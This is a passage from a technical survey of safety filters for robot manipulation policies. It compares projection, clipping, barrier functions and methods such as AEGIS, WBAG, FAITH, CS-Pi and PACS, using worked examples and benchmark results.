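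The choice of units can change which command is selected. Demby's, Uhlmann and DeSouza (2023), in *Achieving Unit-Consistent Pseudo-Inverse-based Path-Planning for Redundant Incommensurate Robotic Manipulators*, simulated a seven-joint arm with one sliding joint that had to trace a circle. The usual method, which picks the smallest joint velocities that produce the hand motion, followed the circle when the sliding joint was measured in metres but failed when it was measured in millimetres. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems* (2018) reports a similar dependence on units when metres are changed to centimetres, and gives a calculation whose results stay consistent under changes of both units and coordinate axes.

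Rotations of the hand raise the same question, because someone has to choose how much a degree of rotation counts relative to a centimetre of movement. Morton and Pavone set all the weights to 1 in their experiments, so a rotation of 1 rad/s counts as much as a movement of 1 m/s. With a tool that extends 20 centimetres from the wrist, that rotation moves the tip at only 0.2 m/s, so the filter tends to avoid turning the tool. This may be appropriate when the robot is carrying a full cup, but not when it has to turn a screwdriver.

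If a gripper's opening is a number from 0 to 1 and joint angles are in radians, opening the gripper fully counts as the same size of change as turning a joint by 57°. When a filter has to keep the fingers clear of an obstacle, the smallest correction might therefore be one that drops the object. *ActSafeGuard* avoids this by leaving the grippers out of the correction.

In *Safe and Steerable Geometric Motion Policies for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Wu, Bonalli and colleagues convert limits from several spaces into linear limits on joint acceleration. The method's results do not depend on which coordinates describe an orientation, but an engineer still has to choose the distance measure in each space.

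### Near a singular posture

Measuring distance at the hand becomes risky when the arm is almost straight. To pull the hand back along the first link at 1 cm/s, the elbow of the two-link arm must turn at 0.02 rad/s if it is bent by 90°, at 0.46 rad/s if it is bent by 5°, and at 2.3 rad/s if it is bent by 1°. When the arm is completely straight, no elbow speed is enough. In this posture, called singular, the hand has lost a direction of motion and J has no inverse. Close to it, the inverse contains very large numbers, so small corrections at the hand can become large ones at the joints.

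Suppose the elbow is at 5° and the policy turns only the shoulder, at 1 rad/s, so the hand rises at about 1 m/s. A wall lies diagonally up and to the right, and the hand is approaching it at 0.67 m/s, above the limit of 0.5 m/s. The nearest safe hand velocity differs from the proposed one by only 0.17 m/s, but it requires the shoulder to reverse to −2.1 rad/s and the elbow to turn at 5.9 rad/s, or 339 degrees per second. The fastest joint on the KUKA arm above reaches 180 degrees per second. If the motor clips the elbow to that speed, the hand moves down at 0.5 m/s instead of up.

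Projection in joint space does much better here. It returns (0.79, −0.10) rad/s, and the hand deviates by 0.26 m/s, which is more than the minimum but harmless by comparison. Shortening gives nearly the same hand motion.

A common remedy is damping, which accepts some error in the hand's motion to keep the joint speeds down. *Closed-Loop Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Robots* (Colomé and Torras) compares existing methods for a robot arm, finds that none of the published filters reliably keeps the matrix well-conditioned, and proposes a new one. Flacco and colleagues scale the command down after damping it, which lets them use less damping and distorts the motion less.

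Morton and Pavone instead use a barrier to keep the arm away from singular postures. For the two-link arm, their measure of distance from singularity is 0.25 times the sine of the elbow angle. Keeping this measure above 0.05 requires the elbow to stay bent by at least 11.5°, which reduces the arm's reach by only 5 millimetres. More can be lost on arms with six joints, since two wrist axes can line up in the middle of the workspace.

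### When the nearest point jumps

If the safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe points is also safe, the nearest safe point is unique. When the proposed command shifts by some distance, such as 2 millimetres, the nearest safe point shifts by at most that distance.

When there is an obstacle in the middle of the workspace, a small change in the command can cause a large jump in the nearest safe position. Suppose the obstacle is a round post with a radius of 5 centimetres, and a policy sends ten target positions a second. If one target is 1 millimetre left of the post's centre and the next is 1 millimetre right of it, the nearest safe position jumps from the post's left edge to its right edge, 10 centimetres away. To cover that distance in a tenth of a second, the robot would have to move at 1 m/s or more, at least four times the speed limit when a technician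 is nearby, and the direct route goes through the post.

A safe set can also be convex in the space of hand positions but split into separate pieces in the space of joint angles. Suppose the hand of the two-link arm has to stay within 0.71 metres of the shoulder. The safe hand positions form a disc, but the elbow must be bent by at least 90° one way or the other. If the policy outputs an elbow angle of +1°, the nearest safe angle is +90°, whereas if it outputs −1°, the nearest is −90°. A 2° change in the policy's output therefore changes the command by 180°.

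Control barrier functions avoid this particular jump, because the joint velocities that satisfy a set of linear inequalities always form a convex set. Shortening avoids large jumps because the result always lies between the current position and the proposed one, so the robot never moves further than the policy proposed. *ActSafeGuard* used shortening on a real arm that guided a ball through an L-shaped corridor, a non-convex shape that standard projection methods do not directly handle. The arm succeeded in all five attempts with the filter and in four out of five without it. This shows that the method works in that setting, but it is little evidence that the filter improves performance.

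Commands can still jump when the limits are convex. Flacco and colleagues found that joint velocities could change abruptly, even when the hand's path was smooth, if the arm was too slow for the task and the algorithm had to scale down the command. Slowing the hand by a further 5 to 15% removed the jumps and, in the case they plotted, added practically no time.

### When projection in joint space is harmless

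The choice between clipping, projecting and shortening doesn't matter for an arm with a single joint if stopping is always allowed, because all three return the same number. It also doesn't matter when the proposed command is already safe, or when only the joints are of interest, such as when an arm folds up in open space.

With several joints, what is lost depends on J. Soroush and Valluri (1999), in *Optimal directionality compensation in processes with input saturation non-linearities*, looked for the legal input whose effect is closest to the original's. They showed that clipping is optimal if the matrix linking inputs to outputs can be made diagonal by reordering its rows or columns, so that each input drives one output. A gantry robot with a separate motor for each axis of motion meets this condition. Clipping one axis still bends a diagonal path, but no other legal command comes closer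 to the requested motion. When a limit involves several axes at once, the nearest legal command is sure to give the closest motion only if the axes also share a common scale, so that equal changes at the motors produce equal changes at the hand.

Most arms don't meet this condition, but an engineer can calculate how much it matters. A correction changes the hand's velocity by J(u* − u₀). In the two-link example, projection in joint space added 0.25 m/s sideways. If the correction lasts one 1-millisecond control cycle, the hand drifts 0.25 millimetres, which feedback will remove. If the limit stays active for a tenth of a second, the hand drifts about 2.5 centimetres, enough to miss a drawer handle or hit the glass beside it.

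## Why can a filter satisfy its own constraint and still let harm through?

A filter enforces an inequality about a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. If the model leaves out an obstacle or the robot's elbow, the inequality can hold at every step while the arm knocks over a glass.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *VLSA* that AEGIS, a filter for VLAs, rules out certain collisions, yet their robot still collided with something in almost a third of the test episodes.

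### How AEGIS works

AEGIS first builds a model of one obstacle, then uses it to edit the hand's velocity.

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image, and names the single object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector draws a box around that object, and depth data from two cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in the room.
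3. The software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it.
4. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the robot's hand. The barrier h is the gap between the two ellipsoids.
5. Twenty times a second, a quadratic program (an optimisation with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits to respect) finds the hand velocity closest to the VLA's that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h.

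At a gap of 5 cm, the hand may therefore approach the obstacle at up to 50 cm/s. Both the limit and the command are in task space, so the filter doesn't need the Jacobian. A separate controller then converts the corrected hand velocity into joint commands.

The theorem guarantees that the hand will not collide with the obstacle if the scene assessment is accurate and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand. The proof also requires a gap between the ellipsoids at the start. The guarantee doesn't cover other objects, the forearm or the elbow, and it covers something in the gripper only as far as the hand's ellipsoid encloses it.

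Step 3 can break the theorem's assumptions. Some of the discarded points are background, but others may belong to the neck of a bottle, in which case the ellipsoid is too small. The hand can then hit the bottle while h is still positive.

### The SafeLIBERO results

Hu and colleagues also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 household tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each of these 32 scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The table compares the π0.5 policy with and without AEGIS when the robot could both move and rotate its hand.

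| Tasks | Collision-free, π0.5 | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (varied layout) | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal (varied instruction) | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object (varied target) | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long (several steps) | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

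Success rose on average partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked the object it had to pick up. The long tasks were the exception. Hu and colleagues note that corrections can push a robot into positions that were rare in its policy's training. But the filter doesn't always make long tasks harder, since success on them rose from 35.8% to 43.8% when the robot could move its hand but not rotate it.

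Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, in which the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced the object, or the point filtering made it appear too small. They add that parts of the arm not covered by the constraint occasionally hit something. They don't say how many collisions each cause produced, but later experiments help to distinguish the causes.

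### Missing obstacles and missing parts of the robot

In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with the simulator supplying the obstacle's name, so the vision-language model could not pick the wrong object. They then compared filters that covered more of the scene and more of the robot. They counted an episode as safe if no object outside the task moved more than 1 centimetre.

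| Filter | Obstacles covered | Parts covered | Safe | Safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 21.3% | 19.0% |
| AEGIS | One | Hand | 70.9% | 51.1% |
| AEGIS with a better detector | One | Hand | 72.9% | 55.6% |
| AEGIS with a better detector | All | Hand | 82.8% | 46.3% |
| WBAG, reduced | All | Hand and held object | 68.4% | 47.0% |
| WBAG, reduced | All | Whole arm | 77.5% | 46.3% |
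| WBAG | All | Whole arm and held object | 97.4% | 59.4% |

AEGIS left 29% of episodes unsafe even with the right name, and a better detector changed little. Most of the improvement came from covering more of the scene and the robot. The two reduced versions of WBAG were less safe than AEGIS with all obstacles covered, probably because AEGIS's bulky ellipsoid extends beyond the hand and encloses part of a held object. WBAG follows the actual shapes more closely, so it has less accidental margin when a shape is missing.

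Wilkinson and colleagues found a similar pattern with their full-body filter, also using true obstacle labels for AEGIS. AEGIS avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes, compared with 76.7% for a filter covering the whole arm and 91.2% when that filter also covered the held object. Total task success was lower than with AEGIS (55.5% against 68.1%), but the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free was about the same. They attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and artefacts of the simulated contacts.

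The safety figures from different papers are not directly comparable because they use different tests. According to *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), the official SafeLIBERO test counts an obstacle as displaced if it moves more than 1 millimetre. Zhen and colleagues allow 10 millimetres, and Wilkinson and colleagues used a third test, based mainly on whether the visible shapes overlap.

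Covering the arm brings back the translation problem that AEGIS avoids. The policy commands the hand, but the elbow's position depends on how the joint controller carries out that command. Zhen and colleagues therefore use an approximate inverse of the Jacobian to predict the joint motion, then calculate how each link's distance to the obstacles will change.

Their guarantee can also fail when the robot grasps an object. If it picks up a long box whose far end is already too close to a vase, the box becomes part of the protected shape, and the constraint is violated before the arm has moved.

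A correct model can also go out of date. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. With a filter that recorded the obstacle's position only at the start, as AEGIS does, the robot still collided in 71% of episodes on average across the four groups of tasks, compared with 76% without a filter. The filter kept the hand away from where the obstacle had been at the start.

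Their own filter updates the obstacles at every step and uses the policy's internal attention to work out which object the robot is reaching for and should be allowed to touch. It reduced collisions to 27%. But with stationary obstacles it also collided in 27% of episodes, compared with 21% for the fixed filter, which had the objects' true identities from the simulator.

### Stopping distance and relative degree

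AEGIS treats the hand's velocity as something it can set directly, but real robots take time to slow down. A robot moving at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which gives the 0.25 metres in the earlier cart example (1 m/s, with 2 m/s² of braking). A limit on position has to take effect at least that far before the boundary.

The ordinary barrier condition can't constrain the command when the command is an acceleration. Let h be the distance d to a wall. Its rate of change is −v, where v is the current speed toward the wall, and doesn't depend on the current command. At any given moment, the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) therefore holds for every possible acceleration or fails for every one, so the filter can't use it to choose among them.

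The commanded acceleration a, measured towards the wall, first appears in the second derivative of h, which is −a. The position limit therefore has relative degree two, the number of times you have to differentiate h before the command appears. A speed limit has relative degree one under the same command, because the first derivative of v_max − v is −a.

The usual remedy is a condition on the second derivative, which *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) generalises to any relative degree. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use this version for joint limits:

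a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4ζ²) d

Here λ sets how late and how hard the robot brakes, and ζ, which is at least 1, adds damping. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) interprets such conditions as a safe distance that depends on speed.

With ζ = 1 and λ = 8 per second, a robot travelling at 1 m/s has to start braking 0.5 metres from the wall. The required braking peaks at about 1.5 m/s², which the brakes can supply. With λ = 24 per second, the robot can keep its full speed until it is 0.17 metres away. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall, even though every command up to the 0.17-metre mark satisfied the constraint. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) addresses this conflict between the barrier and the control limits by penalising the functions that play the role of α.

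*FAITH*, by Zhang and colleagues, simulates a robot whose safety filter ignores the limit on acceleration. The robot had to stay within one unit of the centre of a line, but it was rewarded for moving further out. The share of runs that stayed safe fell from 99.95% with a cautious barrier setting (α = 0.5) to zero with α = 3.

Even a condition with the right relative degree depends on the model of the robot's forces. Muraccioli and colleagues' filter eliminated violations on a real Kinova arm. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, it reduced them from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, although there were none in simulation. If unmodelled forces, such as those from a foot striking the ground, change a joint's acceleration by up to 1 rad/s² and λ is 10 per second, the joint can exceed its speed limit by 0.1 rad/s.

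### Violations between control steps

Barrier conditions describe continuous motion, but a digital controller computes a command and holds it until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only at the updates does not guarantee safety.

AEGIS's settings leave some margin for movement between updates. If the hand is 5 centimetres from a flat surface and approaches at the permitted 50 cm/s, it moves 2.5 centimetres before the next update and doesn't reach the surface. If the filter ran only five times a second, the same command would move the hand 10 centimetres, which is 5 centimetres past the surface.

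Curved boundaries cause violations even when the hand isn't heading outwards. Suppose the hand must stay within 0.7 metres of the shoulder and is moving at 0.5 m/s along the edge of that circle. The condition allows this because the distance to the edge isn't changing at that instant. If the controller holds the velocity for a twentieth of a second, the hand ends up 0.4 millimetres outside the circle, and after half a second it is 4 centimetres outside.

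One remedy is to accept small violations and bound them. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error from holding commands is small enough, which requires frequent updates. Another remedy is to add a margin to the condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares h at one update with its predicted value at the next, and requires enough extra margin to keep the system safe in between. A larger margin protects better against errors between updates but makes the filter intervene more strongly.

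### When no safe command is left

Projection has no answer once the robot is too close to the wall to stop, like the cart at 0.1 metres.

A filter that checks only the next action can steer a robot into such a state. In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) check the whole chunk of ten actions while the policy is generating it, and correct early actions to prevent later collisions. With obstacle positions taken from the simulator, 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes were collision-free. They report 77.9% for AEGIS, which matches Hu and colleagues' result without hand rotation. In that test, AEGIS had to locate the obstacles with cameras, so some of the difference may come from better obstacle data. Looking ahead doesn't help if a person steps into the robot's path.

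Engineers have several ways to make a filter return something when nothing is safe. Zhen and colleagues let theirs exceed the limit at a high penalty, so their guarantee no longer applies. Park and colleagues use an emergency stop, which works only if the robot can stop in time and standing still is safe.

FAITH tries to choose the least harmful action. It trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the worst violation that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. A value of zero or less means that the action leaves a safe way to continue. A second network acts as the filter, and learns to output the action a that minimises

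‖a − a₀‖² + w · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where a₀ is the policy's action, δ a safety margin and w a large weight. If safe actions exist, the second term can fall to zero and the filter picks a safe action close to a₀, much as projection would. If no action is safe, the second term stays positive and dominates, so the filter picks an action close to the one with the smallest predicted violation. For the robot near the wall, this means full braking.

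In the simulation on a line, FAITH kept safe every run that started from a state where safety was possible. From the other starting states, its average worst violation matched that of the mathematically optimal controller. The result depended on the weight w. At a quarter of its chosen maximum, only 0.01% of runs stayed safe.

Zhang and colleagues then tested FAITH on a simulated 29-joint humanoid that had to keep out of an area representing a person. While the robot was walking, FAITH raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4% to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's reward. In episodes that began with a hard push, the share rose from 21.5% to 85.5%. The robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person.

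The best conventional barrier reached 84.5% in the push test, so FAITH's advantage there could be chance. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot entered the protected area by an average of 0.153 metres with FAITH and 0.165 to 0.175 metres with the conventional barriers, a small difference given how much episodes varied. Depth of entry is an incomplete measure of harm because it leaves out speed and effective mass. Q is a learned estimate, so FAITH has no formal guarantee. The tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

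### Limits that exist only as labels on images

Some limits come with no measure of how close the robot is to breaking them. For "do not spill", people can tell from a camera image whether something has spilled, but they can't easily tell how close the robot is to spilling. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, using a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets.

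Their filter works in a latent space, where a trained network summarises each set of camera images as a list of numbers. Another network, the margin function, learns from the labelled images to give safe states a positive score and failures a negative one. Reinforcement learning then estimates, for each possible action, the lowest score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter uses this estimate as its barrier, and accepts an action only if the action's estimate is at least a set fraction of the safest action's.

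An ordinary classifier only has to get the sign of its score right. It learns to give nearly the same high score to every safe image and a low score to every failure, with a steep drop between them. A bag lying flat and a bag about to tip over may both score close to the maximum. Nearly all actions score about the same until the robot is close to spilling, so the filter has no gradient to show which small correction would help. A distance in centimetres would instead fall steadily as the robot approached a spill.

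Nakamura and colleagues penalise the margin function if its slope differs from a chosen value at points on the straight lines between safe and failed latent states. This makes the score fall gradually without extra labels. They also train the action values on an equal mix of data from the safety policy and a task policy. A safety policy might never grasp the bag, so its data alone would provide little information about the actions that the filter has to evaluate.

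The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, the value function can't be much steeper than the margin function, so a smooth margin is enough to make the values smooth. The evidence that a steep margin causes trouble comes from the experiments. In a driving simulation, the slope penalty reduced the largest jump in the score between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate.

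Each method had 20 trials on the real arm from each of three starting positions. The switching filter in the table hands control to the safety policy whenever the proposed action looks too risky.

| Method | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier from an ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
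| Barrier with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The ordinary classifier also prevented every spill in this experiment, so its late signal reduced task success but not safety. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lifting motion, the filter trained without the mixed data made erratic movements and spilled in 20% of trials.

Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The method also assumes that failures are visible in the images. If sweets fall out behind the bag, where neither camera can see them, the score can stay positive throughout the spill.

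## Why can a corrected action be safe and still fail the task?

A corrected action can be safe but implausible (unlikely under the policy), like the motion that avoids the wine glass but misses the drawer handle. Even a correction that suits the task at first can take the robot into a situation that its policy's training data didn't cover, where the policy's next actions are unreliable.

### Unfamiliar states

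Suppose the people who demonstrated a task always approached a mug from the front, so the camera on the robot's wrist always showed the mug. If a filter pushes the hand 15 centimetres sideways to avoid a bottle, the camera may show only an empty table. The policy still outputs a chunk, but it was not trained on any examples with that view. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how a corrected action can lead to an unseen state and then to a failed task, and proposes more diverse demonstrations as a remedy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds that a robot can drift far from its intended path if the filter intervenes often or makes large changes.

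The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which a physical robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) report that the policy completed 77% of attempts without a filter, 43% with a control barrier function that steered the arm away from the person, and 80% with a filter that only slowed the arm along its planned path. Each version had 30 attempts. Plots of the hand's motion show that the barrier filter often pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy then had difficulty recovering. The plots cover a random selection of attempts, so they don't show how many of the failures had this cause.

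Corrections may also add up over a long task because the robot has to return to the same obstacle several times, which is how English and colleagues explain their results on SafeLIBERO's long tasks. The success rate was 76.8% when they corrected chunks during generation, so that the remaining generation steps could adapt to the correction, and 43.8% with AEGIS, which corrects only finished actions. AEGIS still did better on these tasks than no filter.

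The two methods may also have had different time limits. In one scenario where the robot had to put a named object in a basket, the unfiltered policy never succeeded and its attempts averaged exactly 300 steps, which suggests a limit of 300. With English and colleagues' method, attempts in another scenario from the same group averaged 484 steps. Some of that method's improvement may therefore come from extra time.

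### The average of two safe routes

Suppose a glass with a radius of 5 centimetres stands in the robot's way. Half of the policy's motions pass 12 centimetres to the left of the glass's centre and half pass 12 centimetres to the right. All of these motions are safe, but their average goes through the glass.

This matters for gradient guidance, the most common way to steer a flow-matching policy without retraining it. Guidance nudges each generation step towards a lower collision cost. Partway through generation, the chunk is still partly noise, so its own collision cost means little. Guidance therefore uses an estimate of the finished chunk, the average of all the chunks the current mixture could still become. In the example, that average collides with the glass, so guidance starts correcting a policy whose motions were all safe. The cost also has no slope at the exact centre of the glass,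 so guidance has no direction to follow there.

Bhattacharya and colleagues write the error as a swap of two operations. If L is the cost and a the finished chunk, the nudge should follow

E[∇L(a)], the average slope over all possible chunks

but guidance follows

∇L(E[a]), the slope at the average chunk

The two are equal if L is quadratic. Otherwise, the possible error grows with the spread of the possible chunks and with how abruptly the cost's curvature changes. Both tend to be large when guidance is most needed. Many routes are still possible early in generation, and a cost that closely represents "do not touch the glass" has to rise sharply at the glass's surface.

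Averaging can also fail without an obstacle if the policy's actions are joint angles. A two-link arm with links of 0.5 metres can reach a point 0.71 metres in front of its shoulder with the elbow bent 90° either way. Averaging the two sets of joint angles straightens the arm and puts the hand 29 centimetres past the target. Bhattacharya and colleagues found a similar case on a seven-joint arm, where two postures put the hand in positions 0.02 millimetres apart, but the average of their joint angles put it 31 centimetres away.

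### Editing the steps of a chunk separately

Projecting a finished chunk involves no averaging. But if the filter projects each step on its own, the motion can become uneven.

Suppose a chunk moves the hand in a straight line at 20 cm/s, with one target position every tenth of a second. The line passes 3 cm from the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 5 cm, and one target is level with the centre. Projection moves the three targets inside the obstacle to its edge and leaves the others where they were. Every target is now at or outside the edge, but the hand turns by as much as 43° from one step to the next. It slows to 17 cm/s, then speeds up to 29 cm/s as it passes the obstacle, which is 45% faster than planned. It also cuts about 2 mm into the obstacle between targets.

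Problems can also arise at the joins between chunks. Robots usually execute only the first part of a chunk before the policy generates the next one. *SEAM* (2026) describes how one chunk may start to pass an object on one side and the next on the other, which makes the hand reverse sharply at the join. Its smoothing method reduced the jumps between chunks by 27% and kept task success about the same. A filter can also cause these reversals if it pushes one chunk to the left of an obstacle and the next to the right.

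### How CS-Pi revises a correction

Rejection can produce a safe and plausible chunk by generating new chunks until one is safe. Every chunk comes from the policy, but the search can take very long if safe chunks are rare. Projection is much faster but may return an implausible chunk. Bhattacharya and colleagues' method, CS-Pi, combines the two by letting the policy revise the projected chunk.

1. The policy generates a chunk â from pure noise, as usual.
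2. The filter finds the nearest safe chunk, P(â), and measures how far away it is: δ = ‖â − P(â)‖. If δ is practically zero, the robot executes â.
3. Otherwise, the filter mixes the projected chunk with fresh random noise ε:

   n P(â) + (1 − n) ε, where n = k / (k + δ)

4. The policy runs the rest of its generation process from this mixture, which gives a new â. The loop then returns to step 2.

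Generation runs from time 0 (pure noise) to time 1 (a finished chunk), and the mixture re-enters it at time n. The constant k sets how much noise a correction of a given size adds. If k is 10 and the projection moved the chunk by 5, n is 0.67, so a third of the mixture is noise and the policy can change its route. If the projection moved the chunk by 0.1, n is 0.99 and the policy can make only small adjustments.

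Under idealised generation, the new chunk comes from the distribution

q(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−‖a − c‖² / 2σ²), with σ = δ/k

Here π(a) is the policy's distribution and c is the projected chunk, shifted slightly by the random noise. The formula favours chunks that are likely under the policy and close to c. As k approaches zero, the second factor flattens and the method becomes rejection, while as k grows very large, the method becomes projection.

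The loop has a maximum number of rounds, which is five in most of the experiments. If no chunk is safe by then, CS-Pi can project the last one and execute the result, even if it is implausible.

A small test with only two possible routes shows the difference between CS-Pi and projection. The policy's outputs formed two clusters in a plane, and an obstacle completely covered the left one. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster. Every method returned only safe outputs, but CS-Pi moved 85.9% of the blocked draws to the free cluster, rejection moved 92.5%, and projection moved none. Projection left them all at the edge of the obstacle, where they were typically about 35 times less likely under the policy than before correction.

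### Results in two dimensions and on a shelf

Bhattacharya and colleagues then compared CS-Pi with several alternatives on two simulated tasks, both with obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations. In one, a point had to cross a plane to a goal. In the other, a seven-joint arm had to take a 4-centimetre cube from a shelf and place it on a table. An attempt counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task without a collision.

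| Method | Safe success, plane | Safe success, shelf | Reached goal, shelf | Collided, shelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.2% | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient guidance | 67.2% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Trust Sampling (guidance with limits on its steps) | 34.9% | 53.3% | 60.7% | 12.0% |
| Rejection | 79.4% | 34.7% | 68.0% | 38.7% |
| Projection | 99.8% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% |
| SafeDiffuser (barrier correction at each generation step) | 100.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
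| SafeFlowMatcher (barrier corrections alternating with prediction) | 45.2% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 8.0% |
| CS-Pi | 99.0% | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% |

On the shelf, gradient guidance prevented nearly all collisions but kept the robot from reaching the cube in about two thirds of attempts. Projection often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacle, so it had the same problem to a lesser extent. Jerkiness doesn't seem to explain projection's failures, since its average peak jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) was only 8% higher than without a filter.

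An implausible action doesn't always fail. Three methods had at least 99% safe success on the plane, and projection was one of them even though its average plausibility was by far the lowest of the three. Crossing a plane requires little of what the policy learned, so almost any route around the obstacles works. Grasping a cube between obstacles leaves much less room for error. SafeDiffuser fell from 100% on the plane to 13.3% on the shelf, which is a reason not to judge any of these methods by a two-dimensional test.

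CS-Pi's advantage on the shelf is fairly robust, but the 81.3% figure is probably a little high. Four repeat runs with the same settings averaged 75.8%. Without the final projection, CS-Pi reached 74.0%, still well above plain projection.

CS-Pi's advantage seems to have come mainly from repeatedly refining the projected motion, rather than from changing route. On the shelf, k was 50 and the first projection moved a chunk by 0.287 on average. This makes n about 0.994, so the mixture contained less than 1% noise and the next chunk stayed close to the projected one. When Bhattacharya and colleagues used a stopping rule that ended the loop almost immediately, safe success fell to 55–57%, about the same as projection. Adding much more noise (k = 1) gave 66.7%, because the chunks hardly got closer to the safe set between rounds.

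The average plausibility figures also need care because a few extreme chunks affect them strongly. On the shelf, CS-Pi's chunks had a higher average log-likelihood under the policy than the policy's own chunks, 17.96 against 15.02. But CS-Pi's median was 9.68, slightly below the unfiltered policy's 10.00 and above projection's 8.45.

To handle a preference instead of a hard limit, the same loop replaces the projection with a step that lowers a penalty while staying close to the current chunk. In a test where the arm had to reach a point with its gripper facing down, CS-Pi succeeded in 65.6% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for the best gradient guidance. The hand moved as smoothly in task space as it did without the correction, but the peak joint acceleration was about 14 times as high because the arm used its spare joints to turn the gripper.

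### CS-Pi on a real arm

A real Franka arm had to pick up an apple and put it on a blue plate without touching the obstacles. Every method used the same unmodified π0.5 policy and had 10 trials in each of two layouts. Safe success was 10% without a filter, 20% with Trust Sampling, 25% with gradient guidance, 40% with projection and 55% with CS-Pi. CS-Pi had 11 safe successes and projection had 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

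Plausibility also did not predict success in these trials. The chunks from gradient guidance were more likely under the policy than the policy's own chunks, but only a quarter of the trials that used them succeeded safely.

In the robot's logs, about 74% of chunks were safe from the start, and CS-Pi's loop made another 21% safe. The remaining 5% needed the final projection, but these occurred in 15 of the 20 trials. After this projection, a typical chunk still overlapped an obstacle by about 1 centimetre, so the projection did not guarantee safety on this robot. The robot's hand also lagged about 5 centimetres behind its commands, so the arm could touch an obstacle even when its planned path was clear.

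Bhattacharya and colleagues state several other limits of CS-Pi. They have no proof that its loop converges. The method needs a way to calculate the nearest safe chunk. On the real arm, it relied on obstacle positions estimated once at the start, so the scene had to stay still. If the policy gives almost no probability to safe chunks, no method can return one that is both safe and plausible. CS-Pi also looks only one chunk ahead, so the policy can still commit to a route that is safe now and blocked later. It is also slower, taking about 0.14 seconds per control step on the real arm, compared with 0.10 for projection and 0.07 without a filter.

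### Changing the speed and keeping the path

If the obstacle is a person who will soon move away, the robot may not need a different path. It can slow down or wait, then continue as planned. Römer and colleagues' path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) works this way.

1. The policy outputs a chunk of changes in joint angles. Adding them up gives a series of postures for the arm to pass through.
2. A planner calculates the fastest trajectory through these postures that respects the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk.
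3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that stays on the same path.
4. It calculates all the space the robot could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking errors. It also calculates all the space the person could reach in the same time, given a maximum speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement errors. This is called reachability analysis.
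5. If the two regions never overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. If they do, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The filter starts from a safe state and always keeps a verified way to stop, so by induction the robot stays safe as long as the assumptions hold. For tasks that involve contact, PACS also allows the regions to overlap if the robot's kinetic energy is below the limit for the body part involved.

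Suppose the hand is moving towards a person at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. If the person can move at up to 2 m/s, they can cover 40 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are 45 centimetres away. At half the speed, it can wait until they are 21 centimetres away. The robot can therefore keep working near people if it slows down as they approach.

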